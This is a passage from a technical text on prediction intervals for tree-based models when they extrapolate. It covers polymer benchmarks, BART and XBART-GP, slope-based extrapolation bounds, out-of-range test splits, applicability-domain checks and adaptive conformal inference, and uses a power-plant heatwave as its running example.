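In *What Random Splits Measure in Polymer Glass-Transition Prediction*, Han, Shao and colleagues (2026) ran an independent test on 7,367 polymers. They trained a forest of 300 trees to predict the glass-transition temperature, at which a polymer changes from rigid to rubbery, from counts of structural fragments and a few other descriptors. They computed 90% intervals by split conformal prediction and, separately, as the forest's prediction plus or minus 1.645 times the standard deviation of the individual trees' predictions.

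The random forest was tested on a random sample, on polymers with new structural frameworks, on whole chemical classes left out of training, and on the 20% of polymers with the highest transition temperatures. In the last test, every training polymer had a transition temperature below 524.1 kelvin (K).

| Test polymers | Mean error | Conformal coverage | Conformal width | Tree-spread coverage | Tree-spread width |
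|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 25 K | 0.90 | 119 K | 0.97 | 149 K |
| New frameworks | 31 K | 0.85 | 119 K | 0.96 | 171 K |
| New classes | 47 K | 0.68 | 116 K | 0.93 | 217 K |
| Highest temperatures | 96 K | 0.21 | 103 K | 0.24 | 124 K |

The result agrees with the engineering benchmark. Coverage fell from the intended 0.90 to about 0.2, and both kinds of interval were narrowest where the errors were largest. The intervals narrowed partly because removing the highest responses from the training data makes the remaining ones less varied.

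Han and colleagues, however, selected the test polymers by response rather than by input. This makes the test harsher than the heatwave, because a forest cannot predict above its largest training response and so underpredicts every test polymer. With a conformal margin of about 52 K, no interval could reach beyond roughly 576 K, while the dataset extends to 768 K. The inputs were not especially unusual. On a scale from 0 to 1, the test polymers' average similarity to their closest training polymer was 0.68, compared with 0.50 for the withheld classes. Even among the high-temperature polymers with a similarity of at least 0.8, conformal coverage was only 0.48.

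The spread between trees behaved much as the earlier analysis of disagreement would predict. It widened for new classes, which combine fragments in ways the training data lack, and the coverage of the tree-spread intervals stayed at 0.93. For polyphosphazenes, a class with an unusual inorganic backbone, their coverage was 0.84, compared with 0.22 for conformal intervals. But the spread did not consistently widen when the response fell outside the training range.

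Within the high-temperature group, the spread still had a correlation of 0.58 with the size of the error, higher than the 0.46 in the random sample. Trees did better here than in the engineering benchmark, where the correlations were weak. The two results are compatible because inputs that stay in range can reach different leaves and so get different widths. A larger multiplier could have helped here, but calibrating on the random sample would have made the intervals narrower, since the tree-spread intervals already covered 0.97 there and the target was 0.90.

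Han and colleagues also tested models on a second property, the electronic band gap of 4,127 polymers, but measured only point errors, not coverage. Holding out the fifth of polymers with the highest band gaps raised the mean error, averaged over four types of model, from 0.30 to 0.76 standard deviations of the response. The increase was similar for the transition temperature, from 0.26 to 0.81. The band gaps all came from one computational procedure, so disagreement between laboratories cannot explain the increase in error.

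New chemistry alone does not always reduce coverage. *Trust Beyond Accuracy* also predicts glass-transition temperatures, using XGBoost and a support vector model with split conformal intervals. Coverage at the 95% level stayed between 0.942 and 0.961, even when the test polymers came from structural clusters left out of training and the point predictions became less accurate. Han and colleagues also found that leaving out structural clusters was a fairly mild test. It raised their boosted model's mean error from 24 to 31 K, compared with 43 K when they left out whole classes and 80 K when they left out the highest temperatures.

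## Models that extrapolate, and the assumptions they need

In the engineering benchmark, Gaussian processes and neural networks also lost coverage outside the training range, although their predictions did not go flat there. No method can guarantee coverage with a finite interval in a region without data unless it assumes something about the response there.

### Why no finite interval comes with a guarantee

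Suppose the plant's records stop at 24 °C and the engineer needs a 95% interval for an hour at 38 °C. Imagine two plants, A and B, that behave identically up to 24 °C. At 38 °C, plant A produces 411 MW because its output keeps falling, while plant B produces 442 MW because its output levels off. (Leaving out the hourly noise at 38 °C keeps the argument short.)

Every training hour is at or below 24 °C, so records from the two plants have the same distribution. The method computes its interval only from those records and the new temperature, so its intervals for 38 °C also have the same distribution for both plants. If the method is valid for both plants, its intervals must therefore contain 411 MW in at least 95% of datasets from either plant, and the same holds for 442 MW. The intervals miss each value at most 5% of the time, so at least 90% of them contain both values and are at least 31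 MW wide.

The choice of 442 MW was arbitrary. If the output at 38 °C could be any number $y$, a valid interval $C(x)$ must satisfy

$$P\left(y \in C(x)\right) \ge 1 - \alpha \quad \text{for every } y$$

No method with finite intervals can do this, because some values are so extreme that its intervals almost never include them. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves the same inequality for any method that guarantees coverage at every input, whatever the distribution. This underlies the infinite-length result that Barber and colleagues cite. Inside the training range, the proof needs two distributions that differ only very close to one input, so that they are hard to distinguish using the data. Two distributions can differ everywhere outside that range and still be impossible to distinguish.

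More records from cool hours don't help, since both plants would produce the same ones. Assuming a smooth response doesn't help either, because a smooth curve through 442 MW at 24 °C can reach any value at 38 °C. The assumption has to limit how much the curve can change between those temperatures. Lawal and colleagues conclude that any guarantee must come from outside the data. An engineer can use physical knowledge to rule out some of the possible plants, take measurements for a few hours in the new conditions, or decline to give an interval.

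A strong enough assumption does make a guarantee possible. *Optimal Extrapolation Bounds for Sparse Fourier Sums* (2026) considers signals that are sums of at most $k$ waves, observed between −1 and 1, and fitted models of the same form. Up to a distance $\delta \le 1$ outside that range, the total squared error is at most

$$(1 + k\sqrt{\delta})\, e^{O(k\sqrt{\delta})}$$

times the mean squared error inside it. The bound is useful for a few waves and a short distance, but it grows exponentially as the assumption allows more waves.

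An interval from an ordinary tree model also implicitly assumes that the response has the same distribution at $x$ as at the clipped point. The interval works for plant B but not for plant A. The methods below replace this assumption with others.

### Why BART's intervals are also too narrow

BART, short for Bayesian additive regression trees, might seem likely to do better because it starts from an explicit prior. It models the mean response as a sum of $L$ trees plus normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The prior favours small trees. A node at depth $d$ splits with probability

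$$0.95\,(1+d)^{-2}$$

under the usual settings, which is 95% for the first node, 24% for its children and 11% for theirs. The value in each leaf has a normal prior with mean zero and variance $\tau$.

The fitting algorithm draws many complete sets of trees from the posterior. For each set, it adds up the leaf values at $x$ and adds random noise at the estimated level to simulate a response. The prediction interval runs between two quantiles of these simulated responses. It includes some epistemic uncertainty because the trees and leaf values differ between sets.

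Every draw is still a sum of ordinary trees with cuts inside the data, so the draws have the same spread at 38 °C as at the clipped point. That spread also shrinks as data accumulate. For a single tree with $n$ training points in the leaf, the posterior variance of the leaf value is

$$\frac{1}{1/\tau + n/\sigma^2}$$

With $\tau = 228.75$ (the variance of the eight plant outputs) and a noise variance of 16, the formula gives 7.7 for two hours and 0.008 for 2,000 hours. The result at 38 °C is the same as if all 2,000 hours had been at 38 °C. Wang and colleagues point out that the noise variance dominates BART's intervals, so their width is nearly constant outside the data.

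### A Gaussian process in each leaf

Wang and colleagues keep the fitted trees and change only how those trees predict outside the training data. Their method, XBART-GP, uses XBART, a faster variant of BART that grows each tree from the root instead of making small random changes to existing trees.

For every tree in every posterior draw, the algorithm checks whether $x$ is an exterior point, meaning that it lies outside the box around the training points in its leaf. For an interior point, the tree contributes its usual leaf value. For an exterior point, the algorithm draws the tree's contribution from a Gaussian process conditioned on the training data in the leaf. It then adds up the trees' contributions. To limit the effect of outliers, the algorithm bases the box on 95% quantiles of the training data instead of the extremes.

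The Gaussian process has the leaf value as its prior mean. Its kernel, the prior covariance between two inputs, is

$$k(x, x') = \tau \exp\left(-\theta \sum_{i} \frac{(x_i - x'_i)^2}{2\delta_i^2}\right)$$

where $\delta_i$ is the range of feature $i$ in the leaf, $\theta$ is 0.1 and $\tau$ is the variance of the training responses divided by the number of trees. The sum includes only features that the tree split on along the path to the leaf and that some test point exceeds. An irrelevant feature that the tree never used therefore can't widen the interval.

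The kernel determines how quickly the data lose their influence. At a distance of $r$ leaf ranges on one feature, the prior correlation is $e^{-0.05r^2}$, which is 95% at one range, 64% at three and 9% at seven. A process with a single observation $y_0$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between $x$ and that observation shows what happens next. With prior mean $m$, the prediction and its variance are

$$m + \rho\,\frac{\tau}{\tau+\sigma^2}\,(y_0 - m), \qquad \tau\left(1 - \rho^2\,\frac{\tau}{\tau+\sigma^2}\right)$$

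As $\rho$ falls to zero, the prediction returns to $m$ and the variance rises to $\tau$. This reversion to the prior happens with any number of observations if the kernel fades with distance. How much the interval widens therefore depends on the kernel and the prior variance, not on the response in the new region. This is why the widths and coverage of the Gaussian processes in the benchmark varied so much between kernels.

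For example, the hottest leaf of the eight-hour tree contains two hours, 446 MW at 22 °C and 442 MW at 24 °C, and its value is 444 MW. With one tree, $\tau$ is 228.75, and the noise variance is again 16. The ordinary tree's 95% interval is 436 to 452 MW at every temperature in the table.

| Temperature | True mean output | 95% interval with the Gaussian process | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 °C | 437 MW | 428 to 456 MW | 99% |
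| 30 °C | 429 MW | 417 to 464 MW | nearly 100% |
| 34 °C | 420 MW | 413 to 471 MW | 96% |
| 38 °C | 411 MW | 413 to 474 MW | 33% |
| 42 °C | 402 MW | 413 to 475 MW | below 1% |

This is a large improvement on the ordinary tree, whose coverage is 3% at 30 °C and practically zero at 34 °C. But the GP interval stops widening once the correlation is close to zero, while the output keeps falling. With many trees, the prior variances of the leaves sum to at most the variance of the training responses, so the same limit applies to the whole model. Far from the data, XBART-GP's interval is centred on the trees' flat prediction and is roughly wide enough to cover the training responses as a whole.

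The choice of prior mean also affects coverage. A single Gaussian process for all eight hours, with the same prior variance but a prior mean equal to the overall average of 464.5 MW, would approach an interval of 434 to 495 MW. The leaf value is a better prior mean here because it is close to the output of the hottest hours.

*Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* blends the leaf's prediction with a Gaussian process's instead of switching between them at the edge of a box. The weight on the Gaussian process rises smoothly with distance from the centre of the leaf's training data. Near the centre, the leaf adds only a small fixed minimum to the variance, so an interval built from that variance could be too narrow if the responses in the leaf are noisy.

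### How well XBART-GP worked in simulations

Wang and colleagues tested XBART-GP on four known functions. Each training set had 200 points with 10 features, all drawn from a standard normal distribution. The 200 test points came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5, so about half lay outside the training range on at least one feature. They compared XBART-GP with XBART alone and with two methods that build intervals from held-out errors, the jackknife+ and its cross-validated version, each applied to XBART and to a random forest.

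The table gives the coverage of the out-of-range test points, with average interval length in brackets. The target coverage was 90%, and each figure is an average over 10 repetitions.

| True function | XBART-GP | XBART | Jackknife+ with XBART | Jackknife+ with forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the features | 0.816 (6.7) | 0.584 (5.7) | 0.626 (6.1) | 0.656 (8.6) |
| Distance from a fixed point, plus a wave | 0.474 (15.9) | 0.297 (14.0) | 0.305 (14.8) | 0.263 (19.7) |
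| Wave, square and product | 0.705 (13.3) | 0.615 (11.7) | 0.567 (10.1) | 0.584 (13.8) |
| Largest of three features | 0.873 (3.9) | 0.774 (3.6) | 0.798 (3.7) | 0.861 (3.7) |

XBART-GP had the highest coverage in every row, and its intervals were shorter than the forest's in three of the four. But it missed the target in every row and covered less than half of the points in the second, so Wang and colleagues are too generous when they describe its coverage as nearly the desired level. The typical error in the second row was 10.6. If the errors were roughly normal, the intervals would need an average length of about 35 to reach 90% coverage, more than twice what the method gave.

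The improvement came from both wider intervals and more accurate predictions. For the weighted sum, XBART-GP's intervals were 18% wider outside the training range than inside it, while the jackknife+ intervals around a forest were less than 1% wider. The Gaussian process also lowered the root-mean-square error outside the range from 3.5 to 2.5, because it continued some of the local trend.

Wang and colleagues also varied the size of the training set from 50 to 500 points, using the weighted sum. Outside the training range, the coverage of all the comparison methods dropped significantly as the training set grew. XBART-GP's coverage stayed stable at what they describe as close to 90%, though it was 82% for this function in the main test.

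More data probably hurt the comparison methods in two ways. Their errors inside the training range shrank, which narrowed their intervals, but their errors outside it did not shrink as much. A larger sample also has a wider range, so fewer test points fell outside it (40% of the test set, down from 80%), but those that did were more extreme. An engineer who collects more records from the same weather should therefore not expect better coverage in a heatwave, and may get worse coverage.

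Wang and colleagues also adapted the method to estimate treatment effects in groups where everyone or no one was treated. They assumed that the effect does not change abruptly at the edge of the groups that include both treated and untreated people. In simulations with 500 people, about 40% of them in all-treated or all-untreated groups, the gains were small. When the effect varied between people, coverage of individual effects rose from 0.755 to 0.774 in one setting and from 0.759 to 0.792 in another. A rival method that combined BART with a spline had coverage of 0.96 and 0.97, but its intervals were four to seven times as long.

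### Bounds from the slopes in the data

Pfister and Bühlmann assume that the response does nothing more extreme outside the data than it does inside. In the simplest version, the slope of the mean in any direction stays between the smallest and largest slopes in that direction within the training distribution's support. If the data on one feature end at $b$, and the slopes inside run from $m$ to $M$, then for any $x$ above $b$

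$$f(b) + m\,(x - b) \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; f(b) + M\,(x - b)$$

Suppose a curve has slopes between 1 and 3 on the training data and reaches 20 at $x = 10$, where the data end. At $x = 12$, it must lie between $20 + 2 \times 1 = 22$ and $20 + 2 \times 3 = 26$. At 15 it lies between 25 and 35, and at 20 between 30 and 50. The gap between the bounds widens by 2 for every unit beyond $x = 10$. If the curve were a straight line with a slope of 2, the smallest and largest slopes would be equal, and both bounds would lie on the line's continuation.

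The general formula starts from every point $x_0$ in the support and keeps the tightest result. The upper bound is

$$B^{up}(x) = \inf_{x_0}\left( f(x_0) + \lVert x - x_0 \rVert\, \sup_{z} D_v f(z) \right)$$

where $D_v f(z)$ is the slope at $z$ in the direction from $x_0$ to $x$. The lower bound swaps the infimum and the supremum.

Several starting points help most in a gap between data. Suppose the data resume at $x = 14$ with a value of 32. At $x = 12$, the curve must lie between 22 and 26 based on the data to the left, and between $32 - 6 = 26$ and $32 - 2 = 30$ based on the data to the right. Only 26 satisfies both, so the assumption determines the value exactly.

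Pfister and Bühlmann build a prediction interval from the lower bound on the lower quantile and the upper bound on the upper quantile. If both quantiles satisfy the assumption, the interval has at least the nominal coverage at every input, inside or outside the data. This is consistent with the two-plant argument because the assumption rules out most of the possible plants. In practice the bounds have to be estimated, so the coverage is guaranteed only in the limit of a large sample.

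The slope example shows how cautious these intervals are and how they can fail. With noise of standard deviation 1, the 95% interval at $x = 12$ runs from $22 - 1.96$ to $26 + 1.96$. The table gives the coverage of this interval and the one at $x = 15$ for different slopes beyond the data.

| Slope beyond the data | Coverage at 12 | Coverage at 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
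| 3 | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| 4 | 48% | 0.1% |

The interval allows for both the lowest and the highest slope, but the curve follows only one path, so coverage is above 95% even at the steepest slope allowed. When the slope is one step steeper than that, coverage is almost as poor as that of a tree's interval.

The slopes between neighbouring hours in the eight-hour plant data range from −2.5 to −2 MW per degree. Starting from 442 MW at 24 °C, the mean at 38 °C should therefore lie between 407 and 414 MW. Adding the 7.84 MW noise margin on each side gives an interval of 399 to 422 MW, which covers more than 99% of outputs when the true mean is 411 MW. The method works this well partly because the invented hours lie almost on a line. With 4 MW of noise in each hour, slopes between hours 2 degrees apart would have a standard error of 2.8 MW per degree, and the bounds would be far too wide.

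A forest's prediction is a step function with a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the slopes have to come from a smoothed estimate. Pfister and Bühlmann's procedure, Xtrapolation, takes the fitted model's predictions at the training points and uses a second type of forest to decide which points to group. It then fits a polynomial within each group and uses its slope. The procedure works with any model, but Pfister and Bühlmann support the slope estimates with heuristic arguments and simulations rather than a full statistical analysis. With several features, the procedure handles only the version based on slopes. It allows categorical features only if no new categories appear.

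Other versions of the assumption limit the curvature or a higher derivative instead of the slope. A quadratic response has constant curvature, so the curvature version determines it exactly even though its slope keeps growing. But no version suits a response whose derivatives all keep growing, such as $0.1e^{4x}$ from an earlier simulation. With data up to $x = 0.8$, the slope version limits the value at $x = 1$ to at most 4.4 and the curvature version to at most 5.2, but the true value is 5.5. The slope version would probably also fail for the steeply rising resistance of the yacht hulls.

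### The quantile-forest experiments and the extrapolation score

Pfister and Bühlmann tested 80% intervals from quantile forests on two real datasets. They predicted the dry mass of a tree's foliage from its crown area in one, and the age of abalone (a shellfish) from measurements such as length and weight in the other. They divided each dataset into eight parts by crown area or shell length, and predicted each part from the other seven. Predicting the middle parts tested the intervals in a gap in the training data, and predicting the outer parts tested them beyond its range.

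The standard quantile forests covered too few responses in some of these parts, as did conformalised forests and neural networks. Applying the extrapolation bounds removed the shortfall and made little difference on random splits. The forest and the neural network gave quite different intervals for some of the abalone, but they extrapolated similarly with the bounds because both then relied on the same assumption.

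The bounds became conservative, with coverage above 80%, for the inputs that needed the most extrapolation. Pfister and Bühlmann see this as a useful safeguard, but an interval that is wider than necessary is less useful to the engineer for planning. Coverage held up on both datasets, which is evidence that slopes stayed within their earlier range there, but little evidence that they would in other data.

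The gap between the bounds also measures how much extrapolation an input requires. For the mean response, the extrapolation score is

$$S(x) = \frac{B^{up}(x) - B^{lo}(x)}{s}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the residuals. A score of 0 means that the assumption determines the mean exactly, and a score of 1 means that the mean is uncertain by as much as one noise standard deviation. The plant has a score of $7/4 = 1.75$ at 38 °C. Pfister and Bühlmann advise caution with point predictions above 1.

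The score ignores features that do not affect the response, unlike the distance to the nearest training point. In simulations where half the test points lay outside the training data, sorting the points by distance put the half inside the data first, and errors rose sharply after that. When the points were sorted by the score, errors rose only after about 75% of them, including many outside the data where the prediction was still good.

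### Linear leaves and trends

A simpler way to make a forest extrapolate is to add a linear trend. Model trees do this by fitting a linear regression in each leaf. Zhang and colleagues, who forecast Iowa corn yields, instead fit a single lasso to all the training data. A lasso is a linear regression with a penalty that removes weak effects. They then train a forest on the lasso's residuals and add the two predictions. If the penalty is large enough, the trend disappears and the method becomes an ordinary forest.

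This can greatly improve point predictions. Zhang and colleagues simulated three functions, each with and without a shift in one feature that often took it beyond the training data. The combined model had lower errors than a forest in all six settings, with much larger gains under the shift. It also beat the lasso alone unless the true function was linear. Results were similar for concrete strength, which an established rule describes as roughly proportional to the ratio of cement to water. None of these tests measured interval coverage.

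The plant data show how a trend affects a prediction interval. A line fitted to the eight hours falls by 2.23 MW per degree and predicts 411 MW at 38 °C. A forest trained on the residuals would change this prediction by at most about 1 MW, so the example leaves it out. The line's ninth smallest error is 5.1 MW on the ten calibration hours used earlier for split conformal prediction.

| | Flat tree | Fitted line |
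|---|---|---|
| 80% interval at 24 °C | 435 to 453 MW | 437 to 447 MW |
| 80% interval at 38 °C | 435 to 453 MW | 406 to 416 MW |
| Coverage at 38 °C if output keeps falling at the same rate | practically 0 | 80% |
| Coverage at 38 °C if output falls by 3 MW per degree above 24 °C | practically 0 | 8% |

The trend moved the centre of the interval by 33 MW, but the interval is no wider at 38 °C than at 24 °C. It is also narrower than the tree's, because the line fits the training hours better. If the slope changes outside the training range, coverage can collapse again without the interval widening.

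Standard formulas for linear regression widen the interval with distance, but only to allow for error in estimating the slope, not for the possibility that the relation bends. With eight hours of data and a known noise level, the interval is about 39% wider at 38 °C than at 24 °C, but with 7,176 hours spread over the same temperatures, it is less than 0.1% wider.

A good fit inside the training range is weak evidence that the trend continues outside it. Pfister and Bühlmann show two simulated datasets, one with a linear mean and one with a nonlinear mean. A linear regression fitted both about equally well, with typical errors of 0.31 and 0.30, but it extrapolated well only on the linear one.

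Linear leaves have another problem: each slope comes from only a few points. In the leaf with hours at 22 °C and 24 °C, 4 MW of noise gives the slope a standard error of 2.8 MW per degree. At 38 °C, the prediction has a standard error of 42 MW, more than the flat leaf's error of 33 MW. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* warns that linear leaves can extrapolate aggressively and with unjustified confidence, especially if a leaf has few or biased observations.

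*Progression* (2024) also combines a forest with a trend. It transforms the data to a scale on which the relation should become roughly linear at the extremes, then uses the forest's weights to estimate the slope near the edge of the training range. It estimates the conditional median, so it also shifts the centre of a prediction interval but does not provide the interval's width.

### Matching the assumption to what is known

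Each method suits a different kind of knowledge. The table applies several assumptions to the plant at 38 °C, using the eight hours of data and 4 MW of noise.

| What the engineer has reason to believe | Suitable method | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Output levels off above 24 °C | Ordinary tree model | 436 to 452 MW |
| Output never rises with temperature | Upper limit from the hottest hours, lower limit of zero | 0 to 450 MW |
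| Output varies gradually around a typical level | Gaussian process in each leaf | 413 to 474 MW |
| Output falls no faster or slower than in the records | Extrapolation bounds | 399 to 422 MW |
| Output follows a straight line | Trend plus forest | 403 to 419 MW |

A constant is a good choice when the response approaches a known limit and the training data already reach the plateau. Knowing only the direction of an effect gives a bound on one side, which may be enough if the engineer needs to know the most the plant could produce. The Gaussian process is most useful when there is a sound basis for its prior, such as knowing the response's normal range and how quickly it changes.

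Extrapolation bounds suit an engineer who has no formula but believes the records already include the steepest behaviour. This is more plausible if the records cover years of varied weather than if they cover a single mild season. Assuming a trend needs stronger support, ideally a physical law. Pfister and Bühlmann give the example of measuring the gravitational constant in a laboratory and using it to calculate the energy for a rocket launch. The launch is far outside the laboratory data, but the same law applies to both. For a response that repeats, such as one that depends on the time of day, a fixed period is a better assumption than any in the table.

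If the engineer cannot tell whether output will level off or keep falling in a straight line, the interval has to be valid for both plants A and B. Joining the first and last intervals in the table gives a range of 403 to 452 MW, which is 49 MW wide. That is about three times as wide as either interval alone, and most of the width comes from not knowing which plant it is.

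## Deciding when to use a tree model in new conditions

A narrow interval from a tree model is not evidence that the input resembles the training data, although it is tempting to base automatic decisions on interval width.

Suppose the plant's scheduling software uses the earlier four-tree forest and computes 95% intervals from the total variance. If an interval is at most 40 MW wide, the software commits the plant to supplying the interval's lower bound. If the interval is wider, an engineer reviews the forecast first.

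| Temperature | 95% interval | Width | Action | Error of the forest's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.5 °C | 434 to 482 MW | 48 MW | review | about 6 MW |
| 24 °C | 437 to 465 MW | 29 MW | commit 437 MW | 9 MW |
| 38 °C | 437 to 465 MW | 29 MW | commit 437 MW | 40 MW |

Suppose each megawatt-hour the plant fails to deliver costs €200, each megawatt-hour it could have sold but didn't costs €50, and a review costs €500. At 24 °C, the plant falls short by 0.2 MW on average, which costs about €35 an hour. At 38 °C, its mean output is 411 MW, so it falls about 26 MW short, which costs €5,200 an hour. An engineer reviewing that hour might use the extrapolation bounds and commit only 399 MW. The review and 12 MW of lost sales would then cost €1,100.

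The rule flags only one hour for review, the one with the smallest error. Changing the limit wouldn't help, because this forest gives the same interval for every hour at 15 °C or above, so any limit that stops the heatwave forecast also stops the ordinary warm ones. Such a rule can do just as badly on real data. In the polymer tests of Han and colleagues, the intervals were narrowest for the group with the largest errors.

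### Holding out data along the variable that will change

The usual test of a model sets aside a random part of the records, which almost entirely avoids extrapolation. With $n$ training hours, $m$ test hours and no ties, the expected number of test hours hotter than every training hour is only

$$\frac{m}{n+1}$$

A random split with 70% of the records for training and 30% for testing puts, on average, about 0.43 test hours above the training range, whether there are a thousand records or a million. Any such hour is usually only slightly hotter than the rest.

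Lawal and colleagues recommend splitting the data into training and test sets along the variable that will change in deployment, such as temperature or time, as they did in their benchmark. In the eight-hour example, such a test quickly exposes the problem. A tree trained on the six hours up to 18 °C predicts 458 MW in its last leaf, with a 95% interval of 450 to 466 MW. Output in the two withheld hours, at 22 °C and 24 °C, was 446 and 442 MW, both below the interval.

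The way data are split for testing can greatly change a model's measured error. In *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening*, Meng, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested a random forest that predicts a surface's work function, the energy it takes to remove an electron from a material, using calculated values for 58,332 surfaces. With random splits, the mean error was 0.104 electronvolts (eV). Withholding all the surfaces of a material together raised it only to 0.12 eV. But when they trained on work functions from 2 to 10 eV and tested on values outside that range, the error was 1.87 eV. This last split withholds extreme responses, which is a harsher test than withholding extreme inputs, for the same reason as in the polymer test.

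If a model will be used on new machines or sites, the test and calibration sets should each consist of whole machines or sites left out of training. On the aircraft-engine data, Lawal and colleagues compared calibration on whole engines with calibration on random rows, which puts readings from the same engine in both the training and calibration sets. Calibrating on random rows lowered the coverage of split conformal prediction on new engines from 0.96 to 0.90, and from 0.90 to 0.78 in the worst band of remaining engine life.

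The withheld stretch should ideally be about as long as the expected extrapolation, but that may be impossible. The eight hours span 20 degrees, and a heatwave at 38 °C is 14 degrees past the hottest of them. Withholding 14 degrees would leave only the hours up to 10 °C for training. A compromise is to repeat the test with several cutoffs and plot coverage against distance from the cutoff. The final model should train on all the records, because the hottest hours are the most useful for predicting a heatwave. Failing the test is strong evidence against using the model's intervals further out, but passing is weaker evidence in their favour because the response may change beyond the recorded temperatures.

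### Checking inputs at prediction time

The simplest check compares each feature of a new input with its smallest and largest training values, which takes almost no computation. If any feature is outside its range, the model gives the same interval as it would if that feature were set to the nearest training limit. A stricter check uses the model's lowest and highest split thresholds for each feature, because the output is already constant beyond them.

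A range check misses new combinations of familiar values, such as the hot and humid hour. It can also raise many false alarms when there are many features and few records. With 100 training points and 50 independent features, about 63% of new inputs from the same distribution as the training data are out of range on at least one feature.

Distance and density scores consider all the features together. Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare several options in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*. One option accepts every input inside the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains the training data. But if the data form a ring, the hull includes its empty centre. Measuring the distance to the nearest training point avoids this problem, but it treats an input near one outlier the same as an input near hundreds of ordinary points.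 Schultz and colleagues prefer kernel density estimation, which places a small bump on every training point and adds up the bumps.

Their method first rescales each feature to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. It then estimates the density and converts it to a dissimilarity score

$$d(x) = 1 - \frac{\text{density at } x}{\text{highest density at any training point}}$$

Each bump has a limited radius, so $d$ is exactly 1 for an input outside all of them. The table shows the score for the eight plant hours, with a radius of 5 °C, alongside the earlier coverage of the tree's 95% interval.

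| Temperature | Dissimilarity $d$ | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 24 °C | 0.16 | 91% |
| 26 °C | 0.45 | 62% |
| 28 °C | 0.84 | 21% |
| 30 °C | 1 | 3% |
| 38 °C | 1 | practically 0 |

Here the score rises as coverage falls, but how closely the two match depends on the radius and on the slope of the output. If output levelled off above 24 °C, the scores would not change, but the intervals would keep their coverage. The score also stops rising at 29 °C, so it can't be used to tell a mild extrapolation from an extreme one.

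A user still needs a cutoff for $d$. Schultz and colleagues learn it from data held out in two ways, by random splits and by splits that withhold whole clusters of similar points. They label a held-out prediction reliable if its error is smaller than a naive baseline, roughly the error from always predicting the mean. They then choose the cutoff that best balances the share of accepted predictions that are reliable with the share of reliable predictions that are accepted.

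Schultz and colleagues tested the method with random forests and three other types of model on four materials datasets and one artificial one. When they grouped the forests' predictions into ten bins by $d$, a cutoff perfectly separated the accurate bins from the inaccurate ones on four of the five datasets. In a similar test of the forests' error bars, which came from the spread between trees, a cutoff perfectly separated the reliable bins from the unreliable ones on all five. They caution that choosing a cutoff to suit ten bins can overfit. On four datasets, the cutoff was lower for error bars than for predictions (0.46 against 1.00 on one of them), so by these criteria the forests' error bars usually became unreliable before their predictions did.

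The results were weaker for single predictions. On data about diffusion in metals, the cutoff raised the share of reliable predictions from 57% to 96% while keeping 89% of the reliable ones. On three other datasets, the best cutoff accepted nearly every prediction. The score also got worse with more features. On the diffusion data, the balance measure (from 0 to 1) was about 0.09 lower with larger feature sets than with 25 or 50 features.

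A third option is a classifier that learns to separate training inputs from new ones, like the one that estimates density ratios in weighted conformal prediction. It can detect unusual combinations of inputs and shifts in how often familiar inputs occur. But it needs a batch of new inputs to learn from, so a single hot hour is not enough. An engineer could use a week of weather forecasts instead, which would also give an earlier warning.

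| Situation | Range check | Density score | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour at 38 °C | flags it | flags it | needs similar hours in the new batch |
| Hot and humid, both values in range | misses it | flags it if there are few features | needs similar hours in the new batch |
| A warm week in familiar conditions | no flag | no flag | flags the week |
| Extreme value of an irrelevant feature | false alarm | probable false alarm | probable false alarm |
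| Dirty compressor, ordinary weather | misses it | misses it | misses it |

The last row applies to any check on inputs, however sophisticated, because dirt on the compressor doesn't change the recorded inputs.

It is sensible to use both a range check and a density score with a tree model. The range check flags inputs outside the training range, where the interval width is certain to be uninformative. The density score helps identify inputs that are within the range but fall in gaps in the training data.

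### A domain check in a search for new materials

Jacobs, Schultz and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance*, built this density check into random forests for 33 material properties, so every new prediction is labeled "in domain" or "out of domain". Meng and colleagues then used it on a much larger scale to search for surfaces with very low or very high work functions.

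They first calibrated the forest's error bars. The raw error bar, which is the standard deviation of the trees' predictions, was too wide on held-out data, where errors divided by their error bars had a standard deviation of 0.68 instead of 1. A linear rescaling brought this to 1.00. For the domain check they chose a cutoff of $d = 0.97$, where the typical error was about half the standard deviation of the data. This cutoff is stricter than the naive baseline of Schultz and colleagues. In tests, the check correctly rejected 9.4% of all points and wrongly accepted 0.64%, so it caught more than nine in ten of the unreliable points.

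The search began with about 5.5 million compounds. After filters for stability and metallic behaviour, it covered about 11 million surfaces, and the domain check kept about 95% of them. Meng and colleagues selected roughly 20,000 surfaces with extreme predictions, adjusted their atomic positions with a faster simulation, and ran quantum-mechanical calculations on about 1,500 of them. These calculations confirmed 209 surfaces with work functions below 2 eV and 227 above 6 eV. For about 80% of the calculated surfaces, the prediction agreed with the calculation within the error bars.

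This is a good use of a forest, partly because the final training data already included some extreme surfaces. The forest was used to find new materials with values already represented in the training data, and the candidates contained the same chemical elements. The 1.87 eV error in the earlier test suggests that the forest would have done badly without those extreme surfaces. It is hard to know how much the domain check contributed, because Meng and colleagues removed the rejected surfaces before the computationally intensive calculations that would have shown how wrong those predictions were.

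### Changing the interval after each miss

Because a check on inputs can't detect a conditional shift, an operator also has to compare forecasts with outcomes. Even a count of misses (outcomes outside the interval) helps. If 95% intervals still cover 95% of outcomes and misses are independent, the probability of four or more misses in 20 hours is only 1.6%. If coverage has dropped to 75%, the probability is 77%. Real misses often come in clusters, so the false alarm rate will be higher than 1.6%, but the count can detect a drop in coverage whatever the cause.

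Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, uses each outcome to change the next interval. Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series*, give its update rule as

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{miss}_t)$$

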